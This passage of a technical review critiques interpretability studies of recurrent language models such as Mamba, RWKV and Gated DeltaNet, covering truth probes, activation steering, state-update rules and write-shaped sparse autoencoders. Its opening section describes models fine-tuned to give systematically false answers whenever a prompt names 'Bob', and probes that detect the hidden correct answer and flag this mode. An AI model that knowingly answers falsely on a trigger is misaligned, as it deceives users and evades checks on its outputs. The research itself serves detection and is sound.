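The third experiment tested whether a model still represents the correct answer when it gives a false one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B on each of eleven tasks. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob".

They then trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict the correct answer, using only easy questions with "Alice". They tested the probes on hard questions with "Bob" where the two characters would give different answers. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 means the probe's ranking matches the correct answers, 0 means it matches Bob's answers, and 0.5 is chance.

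Probes trained in six ways scored between 0.71 and 0.78 in Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 in BTLM. The paper's main table lists 0.52 for one BTLM probe, but that probe's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71, so the 0.52 is probably a mistake.

The results by task are more informative about universality than the averages. On ten of the eleven tasks, the average scores of the two models differ by 0.05 or less. The exception is a set of science questions, on which Mamba scores 0.85 and BTLM 0.65. Both models score 0.92 on sentiment, and both are at chance on modular addition and squaring. Mamba was hardly better than chance at modular addition even with "Alice", so a probe had little truth to find. The probes also failed on squaring, although Mamba did much better at that task, with an AUROC of 0.77.

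Paulo and colleagues also used the probes to detect when a model was answering as Bob. They recorded the probe outputs from all layers on easy questions with "Alice" and flagged examples whose outputs were far from these. The AUROC of this method was around 0.8 in Mamba and slightly higher in BTLM.

Linear directions in both models' residual streams separate true from false answers, even when the output is false. Paulo and colleagues trained the probes on each model separately and did not compare them, so we don't know whether these directions are the same feature. One could run both probes on the same statements and check whether they make the same mistakes, much as Wang and colleagues compared the activations of SAE features. Probing also can't establish whether a model uses the direction. Steering vectors do change the output, but the steering experiments tested other properties. Paulo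 and colleagues did not run the probing experiment on RWKV.

### Amplifying activations in one layer

In February 2026, Mohan and colleagues used steering to make Mamba more accurate. They multiplied existing activations by a constant instead of adding a vector for a behaviour.

Researchers chose layer 20 of Mamba-130M because a measure of how information spreads over the model's parameters peaked there. They selected the 668 of its 768 dimensions whose values varied most with the step size of the state updates, and set each one to zero to see how much accuracy fell. They then multiplied 435 important dimensions by 5 and 155 less important ones by 2.

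They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks without task-specific tuning. They call the layer a bottleneck and conclude that steering relieves it. But the intervention amplifies 590 of the layer's 768 dimensions (77%), so it hardly targets a narrow channel.

Several of their results are also difficult to reconcile:

- *The gain on instructions.* They report an improvement of 17.5% on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Another table gives an accuracy of 72.5% on IFEval both with and without steering.
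- *The choice of multiplier.* On ordinary text, next-token accuracy was 47.0% without steering and 48.5% with a factor of 5. A factor of 1.5 lowered it to 43.0%, while a factor of 2 raised it to 47.4%. A curve this irregular suggests that chance could account for the gain of 1.5 points.
- *The effect of removal.* Setting the selected dimensions to zero together raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%. If both amplifying and removing these activations help, it is unclear what the layer contributes.

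Mohan and colleagues argue that both interventions help because the layer concentrates too much information in too few dimensions. Even if they are right, the result is not evidence for or against universality, because they applied the interventions only to Mamba and related models, not to a transformer or RWKV.

### Three ways to update a matrix

In Gated DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and Mamba-2, each head has a state in the form of a matrix $S_t$, and all three update it in roughly the same way:

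$$S_t=S_{t-1}D_t+U_t,\qquad \text{out}_t=S_tq_t.$$

$D_t$ determines what happens to the old content, $U_t$ is what the current token writes, and $q_t$ is the query used to read the state. $U_t$ is the product of a value $v_t$ and a key $k_t$, as in the earlier description of Mamba's state as a table.

The difference lies mainly in $D_t$. *SPARE* (2026), a paper on compressing recurrent states, describes how Gated DeltaNet looks up what the state already holds under the current key, then writes only the difference from the new value. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) contrasts this with the Mamba family, which adds its input without such a correction. RWKV-7 makes a similar correction, but with a separate decay for each entry of the key. Mamba-2 uses one decay value for the whole head. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares these updates.

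The last column shows a simple case in which the state holds "sat" under the key for "cat", (1, 0), and the model then writes "lay" under the same key. The decay is 0.9, Gated DeltaNet's write strength $\beta_t$ is 0.8, and the relevant entry of RWKV-7's removal vector $a_t$ is 0.7.

| Model | $D_t$ | $U_t$ | What "cat" then retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_t I$ | $v_tk_t^\top$ | 0.9 "sat" + 1 "lay" |
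| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)$ | $\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$ | 0.18 "sat" + 0.8 "lay" |
| RWKV-7 | $\text{diag}(w_t)-k_t(a_t\circ k_t)^\top$ | $v_tk_t^\top$ | 0.2 "sat" + 1 "lay" |

The table leaves out details such as the step size that scales Mamba-2's write. A transformer has no equivalent of this write because it never merges its keys and values.

### Dictionary items in the shape of a write

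An ordinary SAE can read such a state if researchers first flatten the matrix into a vector. With 128 entries each for the key and the value, this vector has 16,384 numbers. Each dictionary item could then be any pattern of 16,384 numbers, and a single item could mix the writes of many tokens. A real write is a rank-1 matrix, which means that just 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value determine it completely.

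Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint from May, therefore trained SAEs whose items have the same form. Each item $i$ consists of a value direction $\hat v_i$ and a key direction $\hat k_i$, and the SAE rebuilds the state from a few of them:

$$S_t-\bar S\approx\sum_i a_i\,\hat v_i\hat k_i^\top.$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average state and $a_i$ is the strength of the item. The main experiments used the Gated DeltaNet layers of the hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B and 5,000 passages of web text. Young trained a separate SAE with 2,048 items for each head. In the head he studied most closely, only 316 items were ever active on new text.

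He sorted these by how well they aligned with the model's own writes, measured by the cosine between each item and the write at the positions where the item is active. He found 222 aligned items and 94 that hardly resembled any single write. One aligned item is active next to the numerals in lists, and another is active on parts of names that the text has just introduced.

### The replacement test

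Because an item has the same form as a write, it can take a write's place. Young tested this in four steps:

1. He found a position where an item was the most strongly active one in the SAE.
2. He subtracted the model's own write at that position from the state.
3. He added the item instead, scaled by its strength $a_i$, and let the model continue.
4. He measured how far the prediction for the next token had moved from the original, using the KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical.

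He compared the result with two controls: deleting the write without replacing it, and inserting a random item of the same form and strength. The table gives the median KL divergence.

| Model and layer | Learned item | Write deleted | Random item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |
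| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 |

The learned item did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested in Qwen3.5-0.8B and at 88.1% of the 2,500 in Mamba-2. The average over 15 heads in layer 9 of Qwen was 89.3%, so the Qwen result does not depend on a lucky choice of head.

Doing better than deletion is a low bar, however. Suppose a write has length 1 and an item of length $c$ replaces it, with a cosine of $\rho$ between them. The squared distance from the original write is then

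$$1-2c\rho+c^2,$$

compared with 1 after deletion. The item is closer whenever $c$ is less than $2\rho$. For a cosine of 0.262, which was the median for aligned items in Qwen3.5-0.8B, any length below 0.524 is enough. Yet even the best length removes only $\rho^2$, or 7%, of the squared distance.

The replaced writes were imperfect. For a typical item in layer 9, they still changed the model's most likely next token at 40% to 42% of positions, compared with 63% to 70% for deletion. The deletion figures seem to conflict with another of Young's results from the same head, in which deleting the write wherever an aligned item was active raised the prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token. If deletion often changes the most likely token, it should raise the error by more than that.

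Young also tested whether the items need their special form. He trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and took the closest rank-1 matrix to its reconstruction. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, this simpler method reached 91.4%, compared with 91.3% for the special form. The special form helped only in Mamba-2, where it raised the rate from 76.3% to 82.9% in a smaller test.

### Alignment does not predict replacement

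Young expected items to align better with writes in architectures whose updates have a simpler form. The median cosine of the aligned items was 0.262 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, 0.180 in RWKV-7 and 0.0575 in Mamba-2, which he considers consistent with this expectation. But the order is different for the replacement test:

| Model | Median cosine of aligned items | Learned item better than deletion |
|---|---|---|
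| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.262 | 92.4% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.152 | 48% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 0.0575 | 88.1% |

DeltaNet, which has no general decay, had nearly perfect alignment but failed the test, while Mamba-2 had the lowest alignment and passed. DeltaNet's median comes from only six items, however. Even within Qwen3.5-0.8B, items that hardly resembled any write successfully replaced writes at 89.0% of positions, compared with 91.4% for aligned items.

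If an SAE item can replace a write that it does not resemble, the test may measure something other than a match between the two. The SAE was trained on complete states, so an item might help by moving the state towards a common pattern. Inserting an item that was not active at that position would test this. If it worked equally well, the success would have little to do with the particular write.

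Young's explanation of the order by the form of the update is also doubtful. Mamba-2's decay is diagonal, but its write, which he calls diagonal, is the product of a key and a value within each head, like the rank-1 writes of Gated DeltaNet. The low cosine must therefore have another cause.

The failure in RWKV-7 matters most for universality because RWKV-7 is the only RWKV model in the study. Young concludes that learned items beat deletion in RWKV-7, but he reports that they did so only 45.3% of the time, slightly less than half. This test may have been harder than the main one, since he describes scaling each inserted item to the full length of the original write. By the formula above, a full-length item is closer than deletion only if its cosine exceeds 0.5. Repeating the test at the strength the SAE assigns would show whether the problem lies in RWKV-7 or in the scaling.

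Another problem is that replacement was at chance in the head tested in the larger Qwen3.5-4B, even though the SAE reconstructed the state more accurately than in the smaller model. Young concludes that reconstructing a state and matching individual writes are different goals, and that training would have to reward matching writes directly.

The dictionaries also change almost completely with the random seed, an extreme case of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in SAEs. When an SAE was trained on the same head with another seed, fewer than 1% of items had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although the number of aligned items varied by only 4% to 12%. Comparing individual items between Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 would therefore yield few matches even if the two models stored the same information.

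### Writing into the state to change the output

Young also derived a formula for how an item added to the state changes the logit of a later token:

$$\Delta\text{logit}\approx G\,(\hat k_i\cdot q_t)\,(\hat v_i\cdot u).$$

$G$ is the product of all the decay factors between the write and the later token, $q_t$ is the query at that later token, and $u$ is the row of the output matrix for the token whose logit changes. An item has a large effect on that logit if little of it has decayed, the later query matches its key, and its value aligns with $u$. For example, if there are three decay factors of 0.9, the dot product of the key and query is 0.5, and the dot product of the value and $u$ is 2, the logit rises by $0.729\cdot0.5\cdot2$, or about 0.73.

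Young reports that the formula explains 98% of the variation in the measured changes in Qwen3.5-0.8B. He writes in the main text that it has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, he fitted $G$ separately for each combination of prompt, item and token. This leaves little for the formula to predict except that a stronger push has a proportionally larger effect. In a test that used the formula to choose what to write, it predicted the direction of the change in 84.6% of cases but predicted its size poorly, with a correlation of 0.16. In Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, the formula did worse than predicting the average.

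Knowing a token's direction is enough to steer the model in some cases. Young chose tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. He wrote each token's direction into the state of one head at three consecutive positions, at three times the length of a normal write. In 300 trials on only 30 different prompts, the chosen token appeared in every continuation with the edit and in a third of them without it. Tokens that did not suit the context never appeared, and the same edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

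Paulo and colleagues had already steered the recurrent states of Mamba and RWKV-5 in 2024, although Young describes his later work as the first steering of such a state, as far as he knows. Their method was simpler than Young's and worked in both architectures because it required no dictionary and no assumption about the form of a write to the state. It also revealed less, since the difference between two average states does not show which tokens wrote the information or which later tokens read it.
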